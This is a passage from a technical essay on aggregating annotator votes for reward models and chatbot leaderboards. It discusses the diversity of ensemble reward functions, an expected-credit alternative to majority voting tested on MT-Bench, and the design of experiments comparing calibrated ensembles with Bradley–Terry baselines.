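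But random rankings have a tau of about 0, so a low tau is not evidence that a function represents anyone's views. On MultiPref, the second function is negatively correlated with six of the other seven. It may reflect a minority's taste, or it may only cancel part of the first function's error, as the second function did in the five-annotator example.

To help tell these apart, the team could run a control: train several reward models on identical targets with different random seeds and measure tau between them. If those models also agreed on only 60% of pairs, training noise would explain much of the diversity. The team could then ask people whether each function's top responses express a recognisable point of view.

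### When the aggregation method changes a leaderboard

The choice between majorities and finer measures also affects tests that compare finished AI systems. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, propose a replacement for majority voting in such tests. Their method assumes that every response has a true quality level (incorrect, partly correct or correct) and estimates how often each annotator reports one level when the truth is another. Each response then gets its expected credit instead of a single label:

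$$\text{credit}(i)=\sum_{c}\gamma_{ic}\,v(c).$$

Here $\gamma_{ic}$ is the estimated probability that response $i$ has quality level $c$, and $v(c)$ is 0, 0.5 or 1. A system's score is the average credit of its responses.

They tested it on MT-Bench, where 65 annotators had made about 6,700 judgements of responses from six chatbots. Only 17% of responses had unanimous labels. The new method raised the score of one chatbot, Vicuna-13B, from 0.48 to 0.62, but all six chatbots kept their ranks. The ranks did become more stable. When the team repeatedly drew subsets of the annotators, the average standard deviation of a chatbot's rank was 0.26 under majority voting and 0.20 under the new method.

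Five of six systems changed rank on a dataset of medical summaries. The dataset has 39 responses and two annotators, so each system's score is based on four to eight responses. The new method's ranks were also less stable there than majority voting's, with a standard deviation of 0.59 against 0.50. The rank changes are more likely to be noise than corrections. On two further datasets, each with two systems, the methods gave the same order every time.

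On MT-Bench, the treatment of ties mattered more than the aggregation method. The team had to convert each pairwise vote into a quality level for each response. When they counted ties as wins, GPT-3.5 Turbo overtook GPT-4. None of the other five conversions changed the order.

Bonagiri and colleagues define stability as the expected tau between the ranking from all annotators and the ranking from a random subset of them. Stability is useful for a leaderboard, but a stable method can still be wrong. A rule that ignored the votes and ranked systems alphabetically would be perfectly stable. Because the method assumes one true quality level per response, it can also gain stability by discounting a minority with different tastes, as reliability weights do.

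### A decisive comparison

A test to settle whether calibrated ensembles are worth using would need human annotators, at least three responses per prompt, and votes on every pair. Five responses would be better because they form ten pairs, which allow many more combinations of vote shares that no single set of rewards can match.

The test set would need large panels, though the training set would not. With 50 annotators per prompt, the sampling noise in the squared error is at most 0.005. If each person ranked all five responses, 200 prompts would take 10,000 rankings. The right panel size also depends on the measure. In Kohli's data, about ten annotators per training item gave most of the improvement in matching vote distributions, but learning which items divide people took 20 to 50. Kohli expects the exact numbers to differ for other tasks.

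The training votes and the test votes should come from different people. Kohli rebuilt the training labels from 80 of the 100 annotators and tested on the other 20, and the conclusions did not change. With preference data, such a split would show whether an ensemble has learned how the population disagrees or the habits of the particular annotators it was trained on.

The ensemble should compete with the following models, all trained from the same starting model on the same votes:

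- a Bradley–Terry model fitted to vote shares, with its reward gaps converted to probabilities
- a Bradley–Terry model fitted to majority labels, with its confidence adjusted on separate validation data
- the average prediction of eight Bradley–Terry models with different random seeds, which costs as much to train as an eight-function ensemble
- a constant prediction of 50%.

If the ensemble beat the average of eight ordinary models on squared error, the advantage would have to come from its different viewpoints, not the extra computing. The rankings would also allow a stricter test because, unlike pairwise shares, they show people's first choices. Researchers could check whether the ensemble's functions score each response highest as often as people rank it first.

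Researchers would then have to train language models on each set of rewards and collect new votes on the models' answers, because errors on random pairs are a poor guide to errors on the few responses that a strongly optimised model produces. For a fair comparison, every language model should end up equally far from the base model, because a weakly trained model keeps more variety whatever its rewards are.

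The votes on these answers also need more than one measure. Suppose three language models answer the five annotators' prompt. The first always gives R, as the standard fit nearly does after strong optimisation. The second always gives B. The third uses the calibrated ensemble and gives B 60% of the time and R 40%. If identical answers count as half a win each, this mixture beats the model that always gives R by 56% to 44% and loses to the model that always gives B by 54% to 46%. It gives people their first choice 52% of the time, compared with 60% for always giving B, but it is the only one of the three whose answers match the split in first choices. Researchers who reported only win rates would record the mixture as a failure even if its designers wanted it to match that split.
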